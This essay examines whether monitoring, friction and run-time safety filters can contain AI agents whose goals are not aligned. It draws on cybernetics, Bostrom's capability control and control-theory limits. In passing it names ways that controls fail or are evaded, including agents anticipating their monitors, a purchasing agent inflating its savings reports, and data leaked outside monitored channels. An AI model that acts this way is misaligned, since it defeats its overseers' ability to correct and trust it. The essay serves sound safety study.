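# Can feedback loops and friction constrain advanced AI systems without aligning their goals?

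## What does it mean to constrain an AI system without aligning its goals?

AI alignment is the effort to give an AI system goals that match what its developers, its users or people at large want. Containment leaves the system's goals as they are and uses outside limits to restrict what it can do or bring about. Banks do much the same with cashiers when they count the tills every evening and cap the sum that one person may pay out. These rules apply to all cashiers, so the manager does not have to know which ones are honest.

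The distinction matters in practice because of AI agents, which are AI models with access to tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a company's code, that let them take a series of actions as well as answer questions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that it is often difficult to establish precisely which goals an AI system is pursuing. But the people who deploy an agent can still watch what it does, restrict what it can access, make it wait for approval and shut it down. Some writers think such controls could keep even a very advanced system within safe limits, whether or not its goals are aligned.

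### The parts of a feedback loop

Most such arrangements rely on feedback. In a feedback loop, the measured effects of a system determine how someone or something acts on that system next. The usual example is a thermostat. Chin and colleagues describe a person who wants an office to stay within 2°C of 20°C, a range called the set-point. The sensor, a thermometer, measures the temperature. The controller compares the reading with the set-point and determines whether a correction is due, and the actuator, here the heating or cooling, makes the correction. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list doors opening and closing, changes in the weather, and the number of people inside as examples of disturbances that push a house off its set-point. A thermostat works without forecasting any of these because it responds to the temperature whatever the cause of the change. This is a large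 part of its appeal as a model for overseeing machines whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

Negative feedback reduces a deviation, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. Positive feedback increases a deviation, as when a thermostat wired backwards turns on the heating in a warm room and the room keeps getting hotter. Delay is the time between a deviation and the moment its correction takes effect. A radiator that takes an hour to warm up leaves people cold for that hour, and it keeps giving off heat after the thermostat switches it off, so the room gets too warm.

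A company's AI agent can have a counterpart to each of these parts. The right-hand column below shows them for a hypothetical agent that buys office supplies.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set-point | 18–22°C | Approved suppliers only, at most $2,000 a day |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Log of the agent's actions |
| Controller | Circuit that compares the reading with the range | Monitor: a person or a second program that checks the log against the rules |
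| Actuator | Heating and cooling | Permissions that the monitor can withdraw, and a stop command |
| Delay | Time until the room warms up | Time for the monitor to see the entry, for someone to decide, and for the command to take effect |
| Negative feedback | Heating comes on when the room is cold | The monitor lowers the spending limit after a suspicious order |
| Positive feedback | Heating comes on when the room is warm | The company raises the limit whenever the agent reports savings, and the reports are inflated |

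The thermostat analogy is imperfect. Temperature is a single number that a cheap instrument can measure directly. The company has no such measure of good purchasing, so it has to rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. An agent can stay under a daily spending limit and still buy the wrong goods. Unlike a room, an AI agent may also well be able to find out about the controls on it, and may act differently as a result.

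### Alignment, containment and friction

Definitions of control, alignment and containment vary. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. It defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Containment is somewhat wider than control in this sense because it also includes fixed limits without a feedback loop, such as keeping a computer off any network.

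Whether something counts as design or control depends partly on what "the system" includes. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons is an outside constraint on the language model behind it. It is also a design feature of the product that customers buy, which includes both the model and the filter. Song and colleagues use this example to explain why their categories overlap.

Friction is any cost, delay, limit or required permission that makes an action slower or harder without forbidding it. Examples include a waiting period before a payment clears and a required second signature. Friction can work without a sensor, but it often supports a feedback loop by giving the slower party, usually a human, time to check what is happening. Chin and colleagues call for friction when armed forces introduce AI into command decisions. They also suggest that the often-criticized slowness of international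 treaties and institutions may be useful when humanity sets goals under the influence of AI.

AI systems also receive feedback during training. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust its internal parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This feedback loop belongs to alignment because it changes the model itself in an attempt to change what the model aims at. A stop command ends a bad action but does not change the disposition that produced it, so the same agent will probably do the same thing the next time it is in the same situation. Retraining is meant to remove the disposition, though developers who score behaviour cannot be certain that they have changed anything more than behaviour.

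In practice, both loops can use the same log. A company may halt an agent because of a log entry, and the developer may later use the same entry to retrain it. If the agent then behaves better, the improvement alone is not evidence that containment worked, since the retraining may have caused it.

### From cybernetics to the control problem

The vocabulary of loops and regulators comes largely from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a device that, according to the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, stabilised itself automatically, and he set out a general theory of such regulation in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). As Chin and colleagues summarise it, a regulator keeps certain essential variables within an acceptable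 set of values despite disturbances from the environment. To do so, it needs requisite variety, which means enough different responses to counter those disturbances. Regulation in this sense does not require the regulated system to share the regulator's goal, or to have any goal.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common view that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Over a limited range of operations, he argued, machines act far faster than people do, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism has no effect. A stop switch does not solve this problem, because human action is itself a feedback action and depends on information. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets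 no information from his muscles and tendons about his position.

One of his examples unfolds slowly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is ample time to stop a factory, but the owner had no reason to check. So a slow machine can also go uncorrected if the sensor is missing or measures the wrong thing.

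Wiener concluded that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once they have started it, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of that purpose. This leaves open how much error in the goals people can tolerate when they can still correct the machine, and the case for containment depends on the answer.

Wiener also distinguished machines with a fixed policy from machines that learn. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically adjusts those weights based on games won and lost. He reported that draughts programs that learn could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and that tricks that had worked against them earlier could stop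 working. Anyone who designs a constraint for a learning machine has to allow for the possibility that it, too, will stop working.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than any human, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes capability control, which limits what such an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists four methods of capability control. Boxing restricts the channels between the AI and the world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. Stunting limits its hardware speed, memory or data. Tripwires shut the project down if tests or detectors register a forbidden behaviour, ability or internal change.

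Incentive methods show how hard it is to separate Bostrom's two categories, capability control and motivation selection. He imagined an AI whose final goal is to receive tokens, secret strings of numbers that its operators hand over one at a time. The first token yields 99% of all the utility the AI can ever have, the second yields 99% of what remains, and so on, so a long-term plan to secure more tokens later would add almost no utility. If the AI believes that disloyalty carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and that cooperation carries less than 1%, it does best to cooperate. This holds only for an AI that wants the tokens, and somebody has to give it that goal first. Danaher, in the IEET summary, also finds that the method seems to overlap with motivation selection. Bostrom doubted that it would necessarily work, partly because the AI might come to distrust the people who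 administer the rewards, and partly because those people might be unable to tell whether its results were good for them.

Early readers of the book disagreed about the value of capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group, includes the remark that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's unconstrained system could then overtake the constrained one. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI might still do useful work or help people reach a more stable situation. They also report the economist Robin Hanson's view that whether AIs have the right values matters less than whether they belong to the institutions that keep the peace among people. He argued that people trust their neighbours because of those institutions, not because they are confident they share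 the same values.

### What it takes to be in control

Hanson focuses on the society around the machine rather than the machine itself, and Chin and colleagues do something similar when they define control. By their definition, people are in control if they can choose goals they have a plausible chance of reaching, and then reliably reach them. Goals that would come about without any action do not count. So nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, or a fair lottery, which no one can reliably win.

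Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control. The person or group must be able to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change, as a delivery company does when a closed road rules out the planned route. They also need a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Finally, the system must have requisite variety, meaning that its responses are strong enough and timely enough for the disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, as does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. In judging whether these conditions are met, Chin and colleagues count only what a system will in fact do, even if it is capable of more. If a company's staff would never dare to use the stop command during business hours, the company is effectively without one during those hours.

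The remaining condition is that the goals of any subsystems align sufficiently with the goals of the whole. The main example is again the delivery company, which gets its parcels delivered without steering its trucks. It sets routes and schedules and offers drivers a bonus for reaching a target. The drivers still have aims of their own. One may want to learn the guitar, which doesn't matter to the company as long as he practises outside working hours. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

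People could therefore keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI. For instance, most people want the food supply to keep food in the shops. It could do so even if many of the programs that schedule lorries and set prices pursue odd objectives, provided that someone notices shortages and has the means to correct them in time. People can also lose control without any AI taking it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. A court in that position can lose control of its own work.

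The condition about subsystems requires alignment only in the weaker sense this framework gives the word. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one contributes to the other where they meet. A driver who dislikes the company but wants the bonus passes this test, so outside incentives can produce this kind of alignment without changing what anyone ultimately wants. It lasts only as long as the incentives work. If the driver finds a buyer for stolen parcels, the bonus may no longer be enough to prevent theft.

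Chin and colleagues acknowledge that enforced alignment usually reduces what a subsystem can do, while a subsystem with more freedom and power can pursue goals that were previously out of reach, and its goals may shift accordingly. For AI agents, this suggests that constraints that work today may fail for a more capable successor. The framework can't be used to determine when that will happen. It is conceptual, and Chin and colleagues illustrate it with cases and deliberately leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context. It lists parts to inspect but provides no measure of how good each part must be for a given system.

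### Three versions of the claim

The claim that containment can do without alignment comes in versions of very different strength, and evidence against one may leave another standing.

The boldest version of the claim is that containment replaces alignment for any system, however capable. This is true only if people can interfere efficiently, in Wiener's sense, at every level of speed and skill that AI may reach, and if the constraints hold against systems that learn. Success with present-day agents would support it only weakly, while a single kind of system that no workable arrangement could contain would refute it.

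A more cautious version is that containment is enough up to some level of capability, beyond which the system's goals have to be right. Anyone who defends this version has to say where that limit is and how people would notice a system approaching it. Bostrom proposed tripwires for ability as one way to notice, but they depend on tests that detect a new ability before the system can use it to do harm.

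The weakest version of the claim is that containment limits damage while alignment is unfinished. This can be true even if every constraint eventually fails, so the complaint that boxing and tripwires are only delaying tactics has little force against it. It depends on whether there is less harm with the constraints than without them, counting any harm caused by people trusting them too much. The constraints must also stay in place long enough to be useful, which depends on the developers as well as the AI. According to the IEET summary, Bostrom worried that developers might grow impatient with tripwires that repeatedly interrupted their progress, and undermine them.

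## What must a feedback loop sense and do, and how fast?

All three versions of the claim assume that people can build a feedback loop good enough to constrain the system. For simple systems, engineers and mathematicians have worked out how many responses a controller needs, how much information it must receive and how late its corrections can come. AI agents meet some of the assumptions behind these results much better than others.

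### Enough different responses

Ashby derived requisite variety from a game between two players who can both see a table of outcomes. One player, D, stands for the disturbances and picks a row. The other, R, is the regulator, who sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wants the same outcome every time.

Ashby first assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. To get the same outcome in another row, R has to use a different column. With 3 columns, R can get the same outcome in at most 3 rows, so across 9 rows it can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 9 ÷ 3 = 3.

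Suppose that a company's purchasing agent can go wrong in 64 distinct ways and that its monitor has 8 distinct responses. At least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 outcomes remain, so the monitor cannot guarantee the one the company wants. Ashby preferred to count in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Logarithms to base 2 give variety in bits, where one bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. The 64 disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the 8 responses have 3, so the outcomes must have at least 3 bits, or 8 different outcomes. Only more variety in the responses can lower this minimum.

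A regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes to the minimum and still fail. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, note that a measure of variety does not distinguish one fixed outcome from another, so a monitor that produced the same disaster every day would score perfectly. The game also makes regulation easier than it is in practice, because the regulator sees each disturbance before having to respond. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, call this perfect regulator unrealizable because it would have to counter a disturbance while the disturbance was still happening. A thermostat, for example, reacts only after the room has begun to cool.

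The assumption about columns often fails, in the regulator's favour. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, Ashby's minimum becomes:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(responses)

If each of the monitor's 8 responses deals with 8 different faults in the same way, then log k is 3 bits and the minimum falls to zero. "Stop everything" is the extreme case. Its column has the same entry for all 64 faults, which is that the agent buys nothing today. The monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, not identify which fault has occurred. But the office then runs out of paper, and a company that depends on its agent may be unwilling to stop it often.

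Ashby contrasted a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing without needing any information about them. The fencer wears no armour and has to watch the opponent closely to parry each thrust. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, represents the shell's kind of protection in the formula as a constant, K, for buffering. Many containment measures, such as keeping a computer off any network, work like the shell.

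A regulator that works like the fencer needs information, and Ashby showed that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters of intelligence a minute for 8 hours a day, at 2 bits per letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of what he would need for complete regulation. Even if he knew everything, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. People who oversee thousands of AI agents by reading summaries may be in a similar position, although much of what the agents do will be harmless and need no response.

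### What the controller can see and reach

A feedback loop with enough responses still fails if its sensor misses the problem or its actuator cannot affect it. Control theorists call a system observable if its outputs, measured over time, reveal its internal state, and controllable if the available inputs can move that state to any required value.

Suppose an agent manages two accounts and the log shows only their combined balance. The first account doubles every day and the second stays the same. If the total is $30 on Monday and $50 on Tuesday, the extra $20 must have come from the first account, so on Monday it held $20 and the second held $10. An observer who knows how the accounts behave can therefore work out both balances from two readings of the total. But if both accounts double every day, the total rises from $30 to $60 however the money is split, and the observer can't work out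 the split from any number of readings.

The actuator can also be unable to correct some errors. Suppose two accounts both double every day, and the controller can only withdraw the same sum from each. The difference between them then doubles daily whatever the controller withdraws, so a gap of $10 grows to $10,240 in ten days. Even with a perfect log of the growing gap, nobody could close it. Automatic Control LTH (2019), the control department at Lund University, lists this kind of problem in a lecture on the limits of control design.

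An AI agent's goals may be unobservable in a looser sense. An honest purchasing agent and a dishonest one that has not yet had a good opportunity could produce identical logs for months. Containment can still work, because a feedback loop needs to observe the harm, not the motive. *Loop Shaping*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, quotes the control theorist Isaac Horowitz, who asked why anyone should bother to list all of a system's states if only one of them could be measured and used for feedback. A monitor can track spending alone as long as overspending is the only harm that matters. Ignoring the other states becomes a problem when one of them is growing.

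### Does a regulator need a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Taken literally, the title suggests that nobody can constrain an AI agent without a model of it, and people largely lack such a model.

The theorem is much narrower. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, any regulator that reduces the variety of outcomes as far as possible, and is also as simple as possible, must be a homomorphic image of the system, a kind of simplified copy. In Ashby's game, two columns might serve equally well in row 5, and a regulator could choose between them at random without doing any worse. The simplest regulator always gives the same response to the same row. "Model" here means only this rule of one response for each state of the system. It need not include any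 account of how the system works or what it will do next. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that even a thermostat contains a model of room temperature by this standard.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, object that the original theorem's proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. In their own version, an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and the model depends partly on how the observer chooses to look at the regulator. The original theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent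 Systems* (2025) treats the theorem more favorably, as a guide to building systems that represent their surroundings. It counts regulation as good if it keeps the system within a stable range, which is a weaker standard than achieving the best possible outcome.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites Conant and Ashby's theorem and requisite variety as part of his evidence that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The theorem gives this conclusion little support, since a monitor could satisfy it with a plain list of rules. Getting those rules right is a serious practical difficulty, because nobody may know the correct response to a new kind of agent, but this difficulty does not follow from the theorem. Yampolskiy also deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a fixed program that plays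 noughts and crosses. Most systems that people need to contain fall between these two.

### How much information must come back

The data-rate theorem sets a minimum on the information a controller needs if the quantity it controls grows by itself. Suppose a quantity multiplies by λ = 8 at every step unless corrected, and the controller knows its value to within a range 1 unit wide. One step later, the range is 8 units wide. A 3-bit message can distinguish 8 equal parts of that range, so it brings the uncertainty back to 1 unit. A 4-bit message can distinguish 16 parts, which reduces the uncertainty to half a unit. With only 2 bits per step, the uncertainty doubles at every step and is more than 1,000 times as large after ten steps. A better control algorithm can't make up for the missing information, because the controller can't correct the quantity more precisely than it knows its value.

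The controller therefore needs more than log₂ λ bits per step, or more than 3 bits when λ = 8. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the standard result assumes that the system is linear and noise-free and that messages arrive without errors. If several quantities grow at once, their requirements add up, so controlling one that multiplies by 8 each step and another that doubles takes more than 3 + 1 = 4 bits per step.

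*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when a feedback loop's messages travel over a typical error-prone channel, the deviations follow a power law at best. Very large deviations are then far more common than a bell curve would suggest, but the loop's average performance can still look fine for a long time.

The minimum rate of information a feedback loop needs is low for the harms people worry about. A loop needs only slightly more than 1 bit every 10 minutes to contain a harm that doubles in that time. An AI agent's log contains far more than that, but only bits about the growing quantity count. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that an AI agent's feedback is text, such as error messages and search results, whereas an ordinary control loop has a numerical measurement. Monitors that read agents' logs also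 have to extract the relevant facts from text.

More agents also require more monitoring. If 1,000 agents could each cause a separate harm that doubles every 10 minutes, the monitors would need more than 1,000 bits of information every 10 minutes. A reviewer who makes one yes-or-no judgment every 10 seconds supplies at most 60 bits in that time. So the company would need at least 17 reviewers, even if they never made a mistake or took a break.

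### How late a correction may arrive

Suppose that a company's AI agents resend every request that gets no answer. The extra requests slow the servers down, more requests go unanswered, and the excess load doubles every 10 minutes. This corresponds to a growth rate a of ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.069 per minute. The controller throttles the agents in proportion to the excess it has measured, so that twice the excess brings twice the correction. If τ is the delay and k the strength of the correction, the excess x changes as follows:

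rate of change of x = a · x(now) − k · x(τ minutes ago)

Without a delay, any k larger than a would bring the excess down. With a delay, the controller responds to an old reading, so throttling continues after the load has returned to normal. This pushes the load below normal and holds up useful work, and the controller then loosens the throttle too far. If the correction is too weak, the excess keeps growing, and if it is too strong for the delay, these swings get larger each time.

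*Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a general formula for the extra delay that a loop can tolerate: the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency. The crossover frequency is the speed of oscillation at which the loop returns a signal at exactly its original strength. The phase margin is how much further out of step the correction could fall, at that speed, before it began to feed the oscillation. For the server example, the calculation gives:

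longest delay = arctan(ω/a) ÷ ω, where ω = √(k² − a²)

The arctangent of a positive number is always smaller than the number itself, so the longest delay is always below 1/a. In other words, the growth rate times the delay must be less than 1. Here 1/a is 14.4 minutes, the time in which the excess would grow about 2.7-fold without correction. Even that much is available only to a controller so gentle that it barely outpaces the growth:

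| Strength of correction | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the growth rate | 13.5 minutes |
| 2 times the growth rate | 8.7 minutes |
| 5 times the growth rate | 4.0 minutes |

The delay includes any time an alert waits in someone's inbox. In an hour the excess doubles six times, so if it began at 1% of the normal load, it reaches 64%.

A stop command acts only once, so it doesn't set off growing swings, and the 14-minute limit doesn't apply to it. If it works at all, it still works after an hour, but by then the problem is 64 times as large, and stopping it doesn't repair the damage already done.

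More elaborate controllers can tolerate longer delays than a proportional one. But *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) reports an upper bound on the delay that any linear controller can tolerate if its rules stay fixed over time, and adds that the exact maximum is still unknown in general. This bound applies to a single controller that must handle every delay from zero up to the maximum. If the delay is constant and known, a controller can instead act on a forecast of the load at the time its correction will arrive. But the forecast magnifies errors in the reading, so with an hour's delay, an error of one percentage point becomes an error of 64 points.

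None of this applies to a quantity that settles down by itself. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that the tolerable delay for such a system is infinite, since it stays stable even if nothing is done. Harm that accumulates at a steady pace also allows a fairly slow response. An agent that wastes $100 a minute has lost $6,000 after an hour, while a loss that starts at $100 and doubles every 10 minutes has reached $6,400. After two hours the figures are $12,000 and $409,600. An hourly check may be enough for the steady loss, but it is far too slow for the doubling one.

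### What feedback makes worse

Even a loop that meets all these requirements amplifies fast disturbances while dampening slow ones. Suppose a company sets its purchasing agent's budget every morning at the target minus half of the previous day's overspend, or plus half of the underspend. If something pushes spending up by $100 every day, the adjustments reduce the overspend to about $67. But if the push alternates between $100 up one day and $100 down the next, each cut arrives on a day when spending is low anyway. The swings then grow until they settle at $200 either way, twice what they would be without the adjustments.

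The American engineer Hendrik Bode proved that some exchange of this kind is unavoidable. His result uses the sensitivity S, the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without. In the budget example, S is about 0.67 for the steady push and 2 for the alternating one. The logarithm of S is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts. Bode added up these logarithms over all frequencies, from the slowest disturbances to the fastest:

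∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0 for a stable system

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates) for an unstable one

If the system is stable by itself, the improvements and deteriorations cancel exactly. If it contains something that grows, the deteriorations outweigh the improvements, and faster growth widens the gap. This result holds for linear loops in which neither the system nor the controller can respond infinitely fast. Engineers call it the waterbed effect because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface somewhere else. The name appears in the subtitle of *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019).

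Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, gave a lecture on this result in 1989 and published it in 2003 as *Respect the Unstable*. He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Real equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth. All the dirt has to fit below that frequency, although in theory a designer could spread it in a very thin layer over an endless range of high frequencies. In an introduction to the published version, his colleague Karl Johan Åström recalled young researchers saying they had thought only controllability and observability mattered.

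One of Stein's examples was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without correction, a small error in its pitch would grow at a rate of up to 6 per second, doubling in little more than a tenth of a second. Its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. From these two numbers and the performance the designers wanted, Stein calculated that even the best possible controller would amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. Several design teams failed to meet the usual safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. As a rule of thumb, Stein recommended an available bandwidth at least ten times the growth rate. By that rule, a loop controlling a harm that doubles every 10 minutes should be able to accurately follow fluctuations that last only about nine minutes.

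Stein also stressed that an actuator of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system only within a limited region. Suppose the operators of the overloaded servers can shed at most 7 percentage points of load per minute. Once the excess passes about 101% of the normal load, it grows by more than 7 points a minute, and they can't reverse it even with perfect information and no delay. An excess that starts at 1% reaches that point in 67 minutes.

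Stein saw the same pattern in the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The reactor was unstable at low power, and he estimated its growth rate at 1.5 to 2 per second, no faster than a ten-foot broomstick tips over when balanced on a hand. The power controller inserted all its available control rods at full speed, but they were too weak and too slow, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. The operators had earlier switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Stein thought those circuits would have had enough time to save the plant. He also blamed the designers for relying on written rules against running at low power instead of insisting on hardware to enforce them.

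### Which limits apply to AI agents

These results differ a good deal in how much they assume, and so in how far they carry over to AI.

| Result | What it assumes | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requisite variety | A list of disturbances, responses and outcomes | Theorem, for any list that someone can draw up |
| Observability and controllability | Equations for how the state changes | Theorem for account balances and the like, analogy for goals |
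| Conant–Ashby | A regulator that knows the state and is the simplest of the best | Theorem with little practical content |
| Data-rate theorem | Linear growth by a known factor | Theorem for a measured quantity in steady growth, analogy for behaviour |
| Delay limit of 1/a | Linear growth at a known rate, proportional correction | Theorem for a measured quantity in steady growth, analogy for behaviour |
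| Bode's integral | A linear loop of finite bandwidth | Theorem for a loop that fits the equations, analogy for behaviour |

Requisite variety carries over best because it is a fact about tables, and Ashby remarked that no new device could overthrow it. But nobody can list every way in which a capable agent might go wrong, so the table and the number calculated from it cover only the faults someone has thought of. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) add in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* that AI systems influence their environment and, through it, themselves, so it is unclear whether their inputs are independent of their outputs. In Ashby's game the rows, which list the disturbances, stay the same whatever the regulator does, whereas an agent that anticipates its controller could add new ones.

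The data-rate theorem, the delay limit and Bode's integral all require a number that changes according to a known equation. Server load can meet this requirement until its growth slows or speeds up. Two papers partly relax the requirement, though both still start from a quantity that someone can define. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) deals with systems whose equations the designer knows only roughly, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) deals with a system that grows unpredictably.

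There is no agreed quantity for a feedback loop to measure in the agent itself. Wang and colleagues propose treating the agent's context, the running text from which the model works, as its state. That is a reasonable way to describe an agent, but a context is not a number with a growth rate, and there is no accepted measure of how far a context is from a safe one. Their framework is also meant to keep an agent on task, with the agent's own decision rule as the regulator. In containment, the regulator is outside the agent and may be working against it.

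Even as analogies, the results clearly suggest that a faster process needs a faster loop, that a weak actuator can't regain control past a certain point, and that tighter control of one kind of disturbance may worsen another. But nobody can say that overseers have 14 minutes to respond to a misbehaving agent without first measuring how fast the harm grows. We also can't learn from theory how long detection takes in practice. The AI agent incidents of 2026 are better evidence for that.

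### Why simple controllers often work

People who favour governing AI by feedback, among them the researcher Beren Millidge, can reply that simple controllers routinely govern complicated systems. Control engineers would agree. Horowitz held that uncertainty is the main reason to use feedback, and Åström writes in *The Feedback Amplifier* that feedback can make good systems out of bad components and stabilise an unstable one. In simulations for *Stability margins and model-free control* (2014), a simple controller designed without a detailed model of its target steadied an unstable system that had a growth rate of 1.5 per second, despite a delay of 0.2 seconds.

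This success is consistent with the limits. In the simulation, the growth rate times the delay is 0.3, well below 1. The thermostat also needs little variety, because all the disturbances it faces reach the room as heat gained or lost. Two settings are enough for them, so k in Ashby's formula is large. The walls of the house slow every change, and with the heating off the room drifts towards the outside temperature and stays there, so a late correction leaves people cold but doesn't set off a runaway.

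So the reply is persuasive when a harm does not compound and passes through a narrow channel that people can measure. For example, a hard cap of $2,000 a day limits the money leaving an account, whatever the agent's reasons for overspending. The reply is much weaker for harms that share no measurable quantity. An agent under the same cap could still e-mail the company's confidential price list to a competitor without spending any money.

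Checking more often does not close this gap. A monitor that reads the spending log every second instead of every minute will still miss the e-mail. Mohtadi's *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems* shows that when a loop takes readings at intervals, increasing their frequency beyond a certain point brings little improvement.

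## Can a safety filter keep a system within bounds whatever it is trying to do?

A spending cap works whatever the agent's reasons for spending, and a safety filter extends this idea from a single number to a whole machine. The filter checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that could take the system out of a defined set of safe states. The controller may be a pilot, a neural network or a program written by a stranger. This is the strongest engineering case for containment without alignment, because it comes with a mathematical proof that doesn't depend on the controller's goals.

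In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only the jet's motion and a map of the terrain, so it would have done the same if the pilot had been diving on purpose.

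### Switching to a backup controller

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates from about 20 years before that paper. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has verified, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, and a decision module that switches between them. Each cycle has four steps:

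1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module calculates the state to which that action would lead.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The backup controller brakes fully, and the decision module runs ten times a second. At 27.5 metres from the wall, the driver wants to keep going. A tenth of a second later the car would be at 25.5 metres, where it could still stop, so the module allows it. The next request would bring the car to 23.5 metres, where braking would be too late, so the module rejects it. The backup controller then brakes, and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

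The check in step 3 concerns recovery, the central idea of the method. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They call a set of states invariant if a system that starts in the set stays in it forever under a given controller. Only states in such a set count as safe.

Which backup plan is safe depends on the machine. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to circle and a spacecraft has to find a safe orbit. Similarly, an AI agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

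The backup controller can itself be unverified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version that checks each backup plan while the system is running. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

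Hobbs and colleagues point out that making the advanced controller more complex does not make the filter harder to verify, and that engineers can replace the controller without verifying the filter again. If this carried over to AI agents, people could contain a new model with the filter they had built for the old one.

### Barrier functions

Simplex does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function h of the system's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter requires:

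dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The rule lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. Even if h always fell as fast as the rule permits, it would shrink exponentially towards zero without becoming negative.

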